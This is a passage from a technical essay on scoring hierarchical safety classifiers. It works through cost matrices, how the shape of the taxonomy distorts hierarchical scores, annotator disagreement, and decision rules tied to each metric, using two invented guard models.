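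Another, less obvious limit of distances is that the direct path between two categories can't be longer than a detour through a third. If adult content is 1 away from "Safe" and child exploitation is 100 away, the two must be at least 99 apart. An evaluator who uses a distance therefore can't treat the two harms as closely related and also penalize missing one a hundred times as heavily as missing the other. A cost matrix allows this because each penalty is set separately.

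The drawback of a cost matrix is that someone has to choose a penalty for each possible error. The seven labels in the running example need 42 penalties, and the 75 labels of *HaloGuard 1.0* would need 5,550, too many for anyone to consider carefully. A practical compromise is to fill the table from a tree and then correct by hand the few pairs where the tree is badly wrong, such as child exploitation and adult content.

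All the entries in a cost matrix have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan discusses when a cost matrix is reasonable and how to avoid one that is "economically incoherent". Suppose a team enters −1 for catching a threat, because it prevented the harm, and +1 for missing one, because it allowed the harm. The difference between catching and missing is then 2, although only one harm is at stake. If the team enters false alarms at their normal cost, they will count half as much as they should relative to misses.

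### The break-even cost

For A and B, most of the 42 prices don't matter. Let a miss cost 1, a sibling confusion s and a wrong-branch confusion 2s. Both classifiers raise 40 false alarms, so if these have the same price, they cancel out. That leaves:

- A's cost = 60 × s + 10 × 2s + 10 = 80s + 10
- B's cost = 40

A has a lower cost than B when 80s + 10 < 40, or s < 0.375, and the two are equal at s = 0.375. Someone who would accept at least three sibling confusions to avoid one miss should choose A, and someone who would accept only two should choose B.

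The losses disagree because their penalties for a sibling confusion, relative to a miss, fall on different sides of 0.375. Tree distance penalises a sibling confusion half as much as a miss, which is above 0.375. Height penalises it one third as much and the H-loss with divided costs one sixth as much, which are both below. Height favours A only narrowly, by 36.7 to 40 when a miss counts as 1.

The cost assigned to a wrong-branch confusion makes little difference, because A has only 10 of them. The break-even cost falls to 0.33 if they cost as much as a miss and rises to 0.43 if they cost no more than a sibling confusion.

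The break-even cost compares only wrong names and misses because A and B do equally well on safe messages. If A raised 60 false alarms instead of 40, and each had the same cost as a miss, A would have the lower total cost only when s was below 0.125. The extra false alarms would matter even more in ordinary traffic, which has a far larger share of safe messages than this test.

The break-even cost also depends on a fairly small number of harmful messages. B missed 40 of 200, but it might easily miss 34 or 46 in another sample of the same size. If A's results stayed the same, the break-even cost would be 0.30 with 34 misses and 0.45 with 46. An evaluator who sets the cost of a sibling confusion at 0.35 of a miss therefore can't be confident which classifier is better.

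The value of s is an average over the sibling confusions that a classifier makes. Suppose 30 of A's are child exploitation labelled "adult content", which each count as 0.9 of a miss, and the other 30 each count as 0.1. The average is then 0.5, so B has the lower total loss, even though half of A's sibling confusions hardly matter.

### Who sets the costs

The right weight for each error depends on what the labels are for. Lanus and colleagues give the example of a program classifying a house cat. Calling the cat a dog may be worse than calling it a jaguar if the labels are for a question about DNA, but calling it a jaguar is worse if the program monitors a trail camera for animal control. The same holds for harm categories, but they leave the choice of weights to future work.

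Experienced reviewers know which mistakes cause trouble and are often good at ranking errors from mildest to worst, but a ranking doesn't show how much worse one error is than another. Nearly everyone would agree that a sibling confusion is milder than a miss, and that ranking is the same whether s is 0.1 or 0.9. To set s, reviewers would have to answer a question about trade-offs, such as how many threats they would let the system send to the wrong queue in order to catch one more. Their answers will probably differ, and the spread is worth publishing along with the average.

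A team could also base penalties on severity levels, which many taxonomies already have. It would cast the penalty for a miss according to the severity of the harm, and penalize a wrong category only when the predicted harm is milder than the true one. These penalties are asymmetric and need one number per category instead of one per pair. But severity levels only rank harms. If child exploitation is level 5 and insults are level 1, missing the first is five times as bad on a linear scale and 16 times as bad on a scale that doubles at each level, and the labels don't determine which scale to use. Severity also ignores differences in response. Threats and weapon instructions may be equally severe, but in the invented service only a threat goes to a reviewer.

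A service can also derive the weight of each error from its own policy. It knows what action it takes for each label, so it can estimate the effects of a wrong action in minutes of a reviewer's time, days of delay, accounts closed by mistake, or harmful messages delivered. I expect this to give the most defensible weights, though not necessarily precise ones.

The people who run the service have to make these estimates, because they know its rules and are responsible for the results. A public benchmark isn't tied to a single service, so its creators would have to invent a policy or let each reader supply one.

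Critics can fairly call the weights in an explicit cost matrix arbitrary. Nobody can prove that a missed threat is exactly as bad as three misnamed ones, and some people will refuse to weigh a reviewer's time against a person's safety at all. But scores without an explicit cost matrix also weight errors, and their weights are no less arbitrary and harder to notice. A flat score sets s at 1, a score for safe or unsafe sets it at 0, and tree distance sets it at 0.5 in Tree 1 because of how someone drew the tree.

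A more serious problem is that developers can choose penalties that favor their own classifiers. A's developer could set the penalty for a sibling confusion at 0.2 and B's developer could set it at 0.5, and each could publish a table in which their own classifier wins. Fixing the penalties before the test would prevent this. Publishing the break-even penalty would also help, since readers who disagree about the right value can still agree that A is better below 0.375 and B is better above it.

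## How can the shape of the taxonomy distort the score?

Every score that uses the tree also depends on the tree's shape. Tree 2 differs only in lacking the node "Harmful". Neither A nor B changes its predictions, but A's lead on several scores disappears.

### Where "Safe" sits

Hierarchical recall shows the effect most simply. In Tree 2, a harm's ancestor set has two categories, the leaf and its branch. An exact label recovers both, a sibling confusion recovers one, and a wrong-branch confusion recovers none. On the 200 harmful messages, A recovers 120 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 300 of 400 true categories, or 75%. B recovers 160 × 2 = 320 of 400, or 80%. Under Tree 1, A led by 81.7% to 80.0%.

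In Tree 1, A got credit under the "Harmful" node for detecting that a message was harmful, even when it named the wrong harm. Tree 2 has no such node, so a guard that labels a threat "encouragement" of self-harm gets zero recall, the same as a guard that labels it safe.

Removing "Harmful" also changes tree distance, for a related reason. The path from "threats" to "Safe" goes up to the root and down one edge. Without "Harmful", the path is one edge shorter, so the penalty for a miss falls from 4 to 3. The path from "threats" to "encouragement" still has four edges, because it now turns around at the root instead of at "Harmful". A wrong-branch confusion is therefore penalized more than a miss.

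The F-score based on the lowest common ancestor has the same fault. For a miss, the true set is threats, Violence and the root, and the predicted set is "Safe" and the root. They share only the root, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and the F-score is 0.40. For a wrong-branch confusion, both sets have three categories and again share only the root, so the F-score is 0.33. The miss scores higher because its predicted set contains one wrong category instead of two.

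| | A, Tree 1 | B, Tree 1 | A, Tree 2 | B, Tree 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hierarchical recall, harmful messages | 81.7% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Hierarchical F-score, summed | 87.4% | 88.6% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Hierarchical F-score, averaged by message | 92.3% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| F-score weighted by information | 83.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Lowest-common-ancestor F-score | 93.0% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 95.2% |
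| Tree distance, total | 360 | 320 | 310 | 240 |
| Height, total | 230 | 240 | 180 | 160 |
| H-loss with divided costs, total | 63 | 80 | 45 | 40 |

Five of these eight measures favour A under Tree 1, and none does under Tree 2. (The last three rows are losses, so lower is better.)

When errors are scored by tree distance, a deeper taxonomy reduces the penalty for missing harmful content relative to the penalty for placing it in the wrong harm category. If "Safe" sits beside the top categories and the leaves are d edges below the root, a harmful leaf is d + 1 edges from "Safe" and 2d edges from a leaf under another top category. In Stepanov and Smechov's three-level taxonomy, a leaf under self-harm is four edges from "safe and benign" and six from a leaf under cybersecurity.

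The same guard can support either tree. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe" and separately picks from a list of harm categories that includes "Benign". An evaluator could build Tree 1 from the first output, or Tree 2 from the second, with "Benign" on the same level as the harms. The two outputs sometimes disagree. Treating a prompt as unsafe if either output indicated harm raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation data.

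Safe content can also sit inside the harm branches. In the taxonomy of *HaloGuard 1.0*, each harmful policy has a section for harmless messages that resemble the harm. The violence policy covers arson, and its harmless section includes figurative phrases such as "kill it in the market". This structure helps generate training examples, because each harmful prompt gets a safe counterpart on the same topic. Using it as a scoring tree would be dangerous, because a guard that mistook an arson request for harmless talk would get credit for placing it under the violence policy. HaloGuard's developers avoid this by reducing its answers to safe or unsafe for benchmarks.

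Ambiguous messages raise the same question of placement. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) let annotators choose "Needs Caution" when they couldn't call a conversation clearly safe or unsafe, and a service can then block or allow such content. A guard that answers "Safe" for one of these conversations has missed a harm if the taxonomy puts "Needs Caution" under "Harmful", but its answer is merely too general if the label is under "Safe".

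### Giving a miss its own score

Lanus and colleagues consider three ways to score an object that a detector overlooks, and an evaluator can try each of them with "Safe".

One option is to add a "nothing there" node above the root, but the penalty still depends on the label's depth. With "Safe" above "Harmful", a missed threat has a distance of 3, which is still less than the 4 for choosing the wrong branch. Scores based on ancestor sets would do worse, because "Safe" would be an ancestor of every harm. A guard that labelled a threat safe would then have a precision of 1, as if its answer were correct but vague.

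Another possibility is to connect the extra node directly to every label, which makes all misses equally distant. For "Safe", this works only if the new edges are long. With edges of length 1, a miss is penalized less than a sibling confusion, and no two harms are more than 2 apart because the path between them can run through "Safe". With edges of length 5, every miss is penalized more than the worst confusion in Tree 1. But the result is no longer a tree, so it works for distances but not for scores that need a clear set of ancestors.

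The fixed score that Lanus and colleagues prefer carries over best to safety classifiers. It doesn't depend on a path through the taxonomy, so neither the depth of the harm nor the position of "Safe" can affect the score for a miss. The evaluator can set that score lower than the one for any confusion between harm categories.

Their experiment doesn't show how much this matters for ranking. The order of the cautious and the aggressive model stayed the same, but they gave both models the same 10% of missed objects, while A and B differ in how much they miss.

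A fixed score for misses separates them from confusions, but the tree still determines how much credit each confusion gets. With equal edge weights, the upward shift that Lanus and colleagues tested, and a score of 0 for misses and false alarms, A averages 93.0% and B 92.0% under Tree 1. Under Tree 2, the score for a sibling confusion falls from 0.75 to 0.625 and the score for a wrong-branch confusion falls from 0.50 to 0.25, so A and B both average exactly 92.0%.

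The easiest fix is to add a "Harmful" node to the scoring tree, even if the published taxonomy lacks one. The guard doesn't need retraining and its output can stay the same, because every harm category already implies "Harmful".

### Counting the root

The root is in every label's ancestor set, so counting it gives a guard some credit even when its label is completely wrong. In Tree 1, a threat's ancestor set would grow to four categories (threats, Violence, Harmful and the root). A guard that labelled the threat safe would match only the root, but its recall would still be 1/4.

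On a full test of 1,000 messages, counting the root raises the hierarchical F-score of a program that labels every message "Safe" from 66.7% to 81.8%. Leaving the root out solves this problem for ordinary hierarchical precision and recall. Weighting categories by information also removes the root's contribution, because a category that contains every message has a weight of −log₂(1) = 0. The score based on the lowest common ancestor still needs the root.

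### Depth and empty levels

A harm deeper in the tree has more ancestors, so it counts for more in a summed score. Suppose someone adds a level under Violence in Tree 1, so that violent leaves have four categories in their ancestor sets and sexual ones still have three. A test with 100 messages of each kind then has 700 true categories. A guard that misses ten violent messages and gets everything else right has a recall of 94.3%, while one that misses ten sexual messages instead has a recall of 95.7%, even if all ten involve children.

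*Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* identifies the assumption behind this, that deeper categories are more specific. Taxonomies rarely meet that assumption. A team may divide violence four times because it has many violence specialists, but leave an equally narrow harm near the top.

One remedy is to set edge weights so that every path from the root to a leaf has the same total, as Lanus and colleagues do. Adding a level under Violence then divides the existing weight into smaller parts. Another is to weight categories by information. Valmadre proposed an F-score of this kind in 2022. *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* discusses it but leaves it out of the experiments because it did not change the overall ranking of methods on ordinary text collections such as encyclopedia articles. On the invented safety test, it does change the ranking under Tree 1, where B leads on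 the ordinary summed F-score and A leads on the weighted one.

An extra level can change a ranking even if it carries no information. If someone inserts a node called "Policy violation" between "Harmful" and the three branches, every harmful message belongs to it, so it doesn't help tell one kind of harm from another. But a classifier that confuses two sibling categories now gets three of four categories right instead of two of three.

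| Scoring tree | A, recall on harmful messages | B, recall on harmful messages | A, summed F-score | B, summed F-score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree 2 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Tree 1 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| Tree 1 with "Policy violation" | 85.0% | 80.0% | 87.54% | 87.50% |

The empty node puts A slightly ahead on the F-score. Information weights prevent this because a child that contains all of its parent's messages gets a weight of zero. But the weighted score still depends on the tree. Removing "Harmful" lowers A's weighted F-score from 83.4% to 81.7%, entirely because of A's 10 wrong-branch confusions.

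### Splitting and merging categories

When two sibling categories are merged, confusions between them no longer count as errors. Suppose A's 60 sibling confusions are spread evenly over the three branches. If the evaluator merges "threats" with "weapon instructions", 20 errors become correct answers, and A's accuracy on harmful messages rises from 60% to 70%. Merging the leaves in all three branches raises it to 90%. B stays at 80% because it never confuses siblings. Splitting a category has the opposite effect because it creates a distinction that a guard can get wrong.

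Ghosh and colleagues used merging when they tested their guard on OpenAI's moderation data, which follows a different taxonomy. They grouped fine categories into broader themes and counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the same theme as the true label. The guard's accuracy was 92.08% under this rule. They reason, fairly, that content with profane or disturbing language may also be hate speech or violence, so it would be harsh to mark one of those labels wrong. But the figure depends on which categories they merged, and a reader can't compare it with another guard's exact-match accuracy.

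Scoring every system on the same tree solves part of the problem. *Inconsistent Node Flattening for Improving Top-down Hierarchical Classification* (2017) studies classifiers that work better after some nodes of the hierarchy are removed. It computes most of its hierarchical scores on the original hierarchy, so that a method can't gain just by changing the tree. Guard developers could do the same within one study. This is harder across studies, because companies with different harm lists have no original tree in common.

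Detailed taxonomies also carry risks. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists three for its 2,940 subcategories: too few examples in some, inconsistent boundaries and noisy labels. Its developers generate a target number of examples for each subcategory and record which harmless uses are closest to it. These measures improve the training data, but an evaluator who wanted to score all 2,940 subcategories would still need enough reliably labelled test messages in each.

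### Vague answers and extra labels

Partial credit can make a vague answer look better than it is. If a guard labels child exploitation "Sexual", its hierarchical F-score is 0.80, compared with 0.67 for "adult content". The higher score seems fair for accuracy, since "Sexual" isn't wrong, but less fair for usefulness, because the service can't learn from either label that a child is involved.

The F-score also doesn't show whether a wrong label was too general or too specific. In small cases that Kosmopoulos and colleagues constructed, a label one level off in either direction scores 0.80, or 0.66 when the evaluator counts only up to the lowest common ancestor. An evaluator can distinguish the two errors by reporting precision and recall separately. Reporting how often the guard stopped at each level also helps. A guard that may answer only with leaf categories can't give a label that is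 too general.

Extra labels mostly raise recall. If A returned both siblings each time it flagged a message, one of the two labels would always be correct for the 180 harmful messages where it already had the right branch. Its recall on harmful messages would rise from 81.7% to 91.7%, while its precision on the same messages would fall from 84.5% to 71.4%. Anyone who looked only at recall would think the guard had improved, although it would be no better at telling the siblings apart.

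Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026), in *GHiML*, propose a score that penalizes extra labels directly. They work on seafloor photographs, where one image can show several organisms. The calculation has two parts:

- Each true label is paired with at most one predicted label, in the way that gives the highest total similarity. The similarity of a pair is 1 − (their distance ÷ the greatest distance from the true label to anything in the tree). The total is divided by the number of true labels.
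- The result is multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every label beyond the true number. The evaluator chooses how much the first extra label costs.

Xu and colleagues set that penalty at half the score. On Tree 1, a guard that labels a threat both "threats" and "weapon instructions" would score 0.5, compared with 0.86 on the ordinary hierarchical F-score. A guard that answers only "weapon instructions" also scores 0.5, because the distance is 2 out of a possible 4. So a guard that finds the threat but adds a wrong label scores no higher than one that fails to name the threat. That seems too strict for a service where an extra label takes a reviewer a few seconds, though the evaluator can choose a milder setting.

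The position of "Safe" in the tree also affects this score. On Tree 2, labelling a threat "Safe" gives a similarity of 1/4, because the distance is 3 out of a possible 4. Labelling it "encouragement" gives 0, and so does a false alarm. Xu and colleagues had no reason to plan for a "Safe" category because they were classifying the seafloor, which doesn't have one.

Some systems return extra labels because they list a category's ancestors along with it. One contest entry averaged more than ten labels per item this way. Adding ancestors lowers flat accuracy but can raise a score based on the lowest common ancestor, because each added ancestor is another match. Kosmopoulos and colleagues fix this by deleting any label that has a descendant in the same set. If OpenAI's moderation model flags a text as both "sexual" and "sexual/minors", only "sexual/minors" would count.

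### Harms with two parents

Urging someone to hurt themselves is about self-harm, but it is also an attack if it is aimed at a particular person, so a taxonomist might put "encouragement" under both Self-harm and Violence. The path from "encouragement" to "threats" is then four edges long through Self-harm and two through Violence. Confusing the two categories therefore counts as either a wrong-branch error or a sibling confusion, depending on which path is used.

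Ancestor sets include both parents, so a second parent can raise a score as well as lower it. When a guard labels a threat "encouragement", the second parent raises the F-score from 0.33 to 0.57 because the two categories now have Violence in common.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues use the shortest path, which seems reasonable if either parent is a legitimate way to see the harm. But adding parents can shorten that path and never lengthen it, so a developer who links enough categories together will lower the measured distance of a guard's errors without improving the guard. *Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* notes that depth becomes harder to define once a category can have several parents, so weighting errors by depth is not a simple fix.

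### Topic, law or severity

Even when each harm has only one parent, someone has to decide what makes two harms siblings. *HaloGuard 1.0* groups harms in two ways. Its 12 topic clusters put child sexual abuse material beside general sexual content, while its four risk tiers put it with chemical and biological weapons because both call for almost no tolerance. The developers use the tiers to guide the mix of training data and the clusters to make the taxonomy easier to read. They use neither for scoring, but either could be used as a scoring tree.

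A tree based on law would differ again. It might move child exploitation away from adult content and group it with non-sexual crimes. Legal groupings can also be very broad. The "Regulated goods and illicit activity" cluster in *HaloGuard 1.0* contains both human trafficking and regulated professional advice. Confusing the two would count as a near miss under this grouping, though few people would consider it one.

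To see what the choice does to A, suppose 30 of its sibling confusions are child exploitation labelled "adult content", and the other 30 mix up the two self-harm categories. Its 10 wrong-branch confusions are threats labelled "encouragement". Now keep "Harmful" but replace the three topics with three levels of severity:

- Critical: child exploitation and weapon instructions.
- Serious: threats, encouragement and method information.
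- Mild: adult content.

The 30 child exploitation errors become wrong-branch confusions, and the 10 threats become sibling confusions. The self-harm errors do not change. A's recall on harmful messages falls from 81.7% (490/600) to 78.3% (470/600), below B's 80%.

No tree is neutral. A service can group harms by the action it takes on them, and the publishers of a public benchmark could score the same predictions on both a topic tree and a severity tree. The choice of tree matters little if the guard models rank in the same order on both. If the order changes, the list of the most common confusions will usually show why.

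### When annotators disagree

All these scores are calculated as if the true label were correct, but people often disagree about which fine harm category applies. *ATBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' safety, had three graduate students label 50 unsafe records of agents at work. For the source of the risk and the kind of harm that resulted, the students matched the final labels an average of 84.7% of the time on each. For the way the agent failed, they averaged only 67.3%, with individual results from 60% to 72%. The paper attributes the lower agreement to categories that are closer in meaning.

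These percentages suggest a rough limit on what a model can score. A guard that performed as well as one of these students would get about two thirds of the failure types right, and the remaining third wouldn't necessarily be mistakes. But the best model scored 16.5%, so disagreement among people explains little of its poor result.

The labelling method can make agreement look better than it is. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, reports a kappa of 0.839 for harm categories. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But the two annotators only confirmed or rejected a proposed category, so both could accept "harassment" for a message that one of them would have filed under hate speech. The figure also covers only the 291 prompts that both had already judged harmful.

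People also disagree about whether hard cases are safe or harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate prompts that a strong guard model had classified wrongly, on a four-point scale from safe to harmful. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. When the researchers reduced the scale to two labels, kappa was still only 0.55, since neighbouring levels can fall on opposite sides of the cut. When people relabelled prompts from an existing dataset, 27.5% changed between safe and harmful. The rate is probably much lower for ordinary traffic, which is easier to label. Still, these results make it more plausible that, as *HaloGuard 1.0* reports, most of its guard's apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels, though the developers were judging their own guard.

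Hierarchical scores reduce the effect of labelling errors when the wrong label is a sibling of the right one. Suppose 15% of the harmful messages in a test are mislabelled with a sibling category. A perfect classifier would have an exact accuracy of 85%, but its hierarchical recall would be 95% under Tree 1 and 92.5% under Tree 2. If the annotators had instead labelled harmful messages as safe, partial credit would not help, because the classifier's correct answers would count as false alarms. Noisy labels also make B's results look suspicious. B has no sibling confusions, which is very unlikely on real data because even a perfect classifier would disagree with some of the labels.

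Ghosh and colleagues collected at least three annotations for each conversation, with agreement of about 74%, and decided by majority vote whether it was safe. The vote discards any disagreement among annotators. An evaluator could preserve it by accepting any category that at least two annotators chose, or by giving annotators part credit for near agreement, as the score does for guards. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, tried the second approach when comparing an AI judge's safety ratings with people's. Average kappa rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, but for misinformation it rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so many of the disagreements there were partial. If an evaluator measured people's agreement on harm categories with the same tree and penalties as the guard's errors, readers could see how much of the guard's lost score a careful person would also have lost.

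## How does the chosen score change what the classifier decides?

So far, the predictions of A and B have stayed fixed while the scores changed. But a developer who knows which score an evaluator will use can change the predictions too, often without retraining the model. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label, and a decision rule then turns those probabilities into an answer. Each score has its own best decision rule, so the same model may block a message under one score and deliver it under another.

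### The lowest expected cost

For any table of costs, the best rule is to work out the average cost of each possible answer and pick the cheapest:

expected cost of an answer = Σ (probability of each true label × cost of the answer if that label is true)

When the only answers are "safe" and "harmful", this comes down to a threshold, as Elkan showed in 2001. If p is the probability that a message is harmful, delivering it costs p times the cost of a miss on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when:

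p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the threshold is 0.1, so the guard should flag any message with a higher probability of harm. Take 100 messages that each have a 15% chance of being harmful. Flagging them all causes about 85 false alarms, while delivering them all causes about 15 misses, which count as much as 135 false alarms. If misses and false alarms counted equally, the threshold would be 0.5, and the service would deliver all 100.

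A comparison of A and B is therefore partly a comparison of their thresholds. Lowering B's threshold would probably catch some of the 40 harmful messages B misses, but would also cause more false alarms.

If a score penalizes every wrong label equally, choosing the most likely label gives the lowest expected penalty. Plaud and colleagues point out that researchers often keep this rule when they evaluate models with hierarchical scores, although it is no longer the best one.

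### The rule for tree distance

With tree distance, a classifier may score better by answering with a broad category. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Hierarchical Classification*, proved that the best answer is the deepest category whose total probability, including all its subcategories, is above 0.5.

Suppose a guard could answer "Harmful" or the more specific "Violence". If the message is violent, "Violence" is one edge closer to the truth than "Harmful", and otherwise it is one edge further away. Choosing "Violence" therefore reduces the expected distance from the truth only if the message is more likely than not to be violent. The length of the edge doesn't matter, because the distance shrinks or grows by the same amount. A developer who lengthens the edge above "Safe" to make a guard more cautious will change its score but not its best answer,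 as long as the guard may answer with any category.

Cao, Feng and An (2024), in *Consistent Hierarchical Classification with A Generalized Metric*, consider 0.5 too weak a guarantee for risky tasks. They add a penalty c, between 0 and 1, for each level the answer descends, which raises the threshold to (1 + c)/2. If c is 0.4, a category needs a probability of 0.7. The classifier then gives broader answers that are more often right.

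Neither rule suits safety well. "Safe" is a category in the tree too, and tree distance penalizes a false alarm as much as a miss. A guard that follows the 0.5 rule will call a message safe when it has a 15% chance of being harmful, even if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Setting c to 0.8 would raise the threshold to 0.9 for both "Safe" and "Harmful". For any message with a probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.9, the best-scoring answer would be the root, which covers everything. The service would still have to decide what to do with those messages.

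An undergraduate project came closer to what a safety team needs. Mekala and Gupta (2018), in *Bayes-optimal Hierarchical Classification over Asymmetric Tree-Distance Loss*, give each edge one cost for going down it wrongly and another for wrongly stopping above it. Each category then has its own threshold:

threshold = cost of going down wrongly / (cost of going down wrongly + cost of stopping wrongly)

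The two costs could be 1 and 9 for "Harmful", which gives a threshold of 0.1, and 9 and 1 for "Safe", which gives 0.9. Mekala and Gupta's proof assumes thresholds of at least 0.5, so it doesn't cover this case, but we can calculate the expected costs in Tree 1 directly. Suppose all other edges cost 1 in both directions, and a message has a 15% chance of being harmful, spread evenly over the six harms. The expected cost is then 2.0 for "Harmful" and 3.0 for "Safe", so the guard flags the message.

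### One message with six possible harms

Suppose a classifier gives a message a probability of 0.40 for "Safe" and 0.10 for each of the six harms. "Safe" is the most likely single label, but the message is more likely to be harmful than not, because the harms' probabilities add up to 0.60.

The expected tree distance for each possible answer is:

| Answer | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| root | 2.2 | 1.6 |
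| Safe | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Harmful | 2.0 | not in the tree |
| A branch, e.g. Violence | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| A leaf, e.g. threats | 3.4 | 3.0 |

In Tree 1 the best answer is "Harmful", with a total probability of 0.60. The guard can stop the message on that basis without identifying the specific harm. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) gives a similar medical example, in which a model that is uncertain of a tumour's exact type can still classify it as malignant with 99% confidence.

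In Tree 2, only the root has a probability above 0.5. The root covers both safe and harmful messages, so a service can't act on it. If the developer doesn't allow the root as an answer, "Safe" has the lowest expected distance and the service delivers the message. Removing the "Harmful" node therefore changes what users see as well as the scores.

The permitted answers affect the decision as much as the tree does. If a guard must choose a leaf or "Safe", as A and B do, tree distance favours "Safe" even in Tree 1, by 2.4 to 3.4. Under the same restriction, the H-loss with divided costs favours naming one of the harms, by 0.55 to 0.60, because it penalises a wrong name so lightly.

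A service can avoid this problem by making two decisions. It first adds up the probabilities of all the harms and compares the total with a threshold based on how bad it considers missed harms and false alarms. If it flags the message, it then chooses a category. With a threshold of 0.1, the service flags the message under either tree, and the hierarchical score affects only which category it chooses. A guard that gives each category a separate score, with a threshold of 0.5 for each, doesn't check this total and would label the message safe.

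### Finding the best answer for any score

Plaud and colleagues developed a general method that uses a trained classifier's probabilities to look for the answer with the lowest expected loss under a given score. The answer can be a leaf, any category in the tree, or a set of categories.

Checking every category is slow if a hierarchy has thousands of them and the classifier has many items to label. Plaud and colleagues therefore calculate two limits for each category from the cost table. A category whose probability is below the lower limit can't be the best answer, and one whose probability is above the upper limit is a better answer than its parent. The method then compares the expected costs of the few categories that remain. For tree distance, both limits are 0.5, which gives the rule of Ramaswamy and colleagues. On the image hierarchies Plaud and colleagues used, their method was about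 60 times as fast as checking every category.

The hierarchical F-score allows sets of categories as answers, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Plaud and colleagues use the version that scores each example separately and counts the root. They prove that a category can't belong to the best set if its probability is below:

1 / (1 + β² × (depth of its deepest leaf + 1))

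For the message above, with Tree 1 and β = 1, this limit is 0.20 for every harm category and 0.33 for "Safe", which excludes all six leaves. For each possible set size, the method then picks the categories that add most to the expected score, and it keeps the set with the highest expected score.

For this message, choosing "Safe" and "Harmful" together gives the highest expected F-score, 0.66, compared with 0.60 for either label alone. But a service can't both deliver a message and block it, so anyone who applies this rule to a guard should forbid contradictory answers.

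### Results on images

Plaud and colleagues tested their rules on two collections of images. The first has 15,200 test images and 608 leaf categories in a 12-level tree. The second has 40,737 test images and covers 1,010 species in a 7-level tree. They compared their rules with common alternatives on six scores, using existing image classifiers and a smaller network that they trained in several ways.

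The gains were mostly modest, ranging from 1% to 5% for five of the scores and reaching 10% for tree distance. These percentages compare the best rule with the average of all the other rules, some of which are weak. For ResNet-18, a standard network, the average tree distance was 1.59 with the most likely leaf, 1.49 with the best of the alternatives and 1.41 with the 0.5 rule. Its hierarchical F-score rose from 90.6 to 91.1 when the matching rule replaced the most likely leaf. With β = 2, which favours recall, it rose from 90.6 to 92.1.

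The gains are small because the rules usually agree. If a model is almost certain that an image shows a piano, any sensible rule will choose "piano". To test harder cases, Plaud and colleagues blurred the images more and more without retraining the models. In one example, a photograph of a golden retriever, the answer from the rule for the F-score changed from "golden retriever" to "hunting dog", which was vaguer but still correct. The 0.5 rule's answer became as vague as "carnivore". The most likely leaf was still a specific label, but it was wrong at the two highest levels of blur.

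Across all the images, the other rules fell further behind the best one as the blur increased, both for tree distance and for the F-scores. For two other scores, the gap first shrank and then grew. The six-harm message is like a heavily blurred image because its probability is spread over many labels. The choice of decision rule probably matters most for such messages, which are also the ones a safety team most needs to get right.

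The experiments used only images, and Plaud and colleagues leave text to later work. Their method also assumes that each item has one true leaf. As *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* notes, recent work on text usually treats hierarchical classification as an ordinary problem with several labels per item. The method would need changes to handle a message that contains both a threat and encouragement of self-harm.

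### When the probabilities are wrong

The proofs that these decision rules are optimal assume the true probabilities, but a trained model only estimates them, so an optimal rule can lose in practice. In the tests of tree distance, the 0.5 rule performed best for 18 of the 20 models. For the other two, which were among the most accurate, simpler rules did better, including choosing the most likely leaf. Those two models may have been underconfident, which would make the 0.5 rule stop at a broad category when the specific label was right.

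A service needs calibration. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026), which studies calibration on a tree of labels, uses a strict definition. Among all the messages that a classifier gives the same set of probabilities, the true labels must occur with exactly those frequencies. For instance, of all the messages that get 0.40 for "Safe" and 0.10 for each harm, 40% should be safe.

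A guard that is well calibrated on a test set can lose its calibration on real traffic. Suppose its probabilities are right for a test in which 20% of messages are harmful, but only 1% of real messages are. If harmful and safe messages otherwise look the same in both, a probability of 0.60 should fall to about 0.06. That is below the threshold of 0.1, so a service that kept the old probabilities would flag many messages that it should deliver, given how it weighs missed harm against false alarms.

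*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a way to limit a classifier's average error. The developer chooses the maximum, and the method uses labelled examples to set how broad the answers must be to stay below it. For hierarchies, the error is zero if the chosen category contains the true label, and otherwise it depends on the distance between them. This guarantee alone would do little for a safety service, because the root category contains every label and a classifier could meet any limit by always choosing it. Like plain accuracy, the average error can also look good when harm is rare, even if the classifier misses much of it.

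### Training on the hierarchy

Developers can also use the tree during training, which changes the probabilities themselves. Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct label. Bertinetto and colleagues tried two ways of adding the tree to this loss.

Hierarchical cross-entropy splits a label's probability into steps down the tree. In Tree 1, the probability of "threats" is the probability of "Harmful", times the probability of "Violence" given "Harmful", times the probability of "threats" given "Violence". The loss penalizes a low probability at each step but gives less weight to the lower steps. A setting called α controls how quickly the weight falls.

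The other approach, soft labels, changes the training target by giving some probability to related labels instead of assigning 100% to the correct one. With the setting β at 5 (unrelated to the β in the F-score), a threat in Tree 1 would have a target of about 75% for "threats", 14% for "weapon instructions", 2.7% for each of the other four harms and 0.5% for "Safe". The total for harm is 99.5%, so a threshold on that total would work much as before, but a threshold on a single leaf might not, because the model learns to assign only 75% to "threats" even when the threat is clear.

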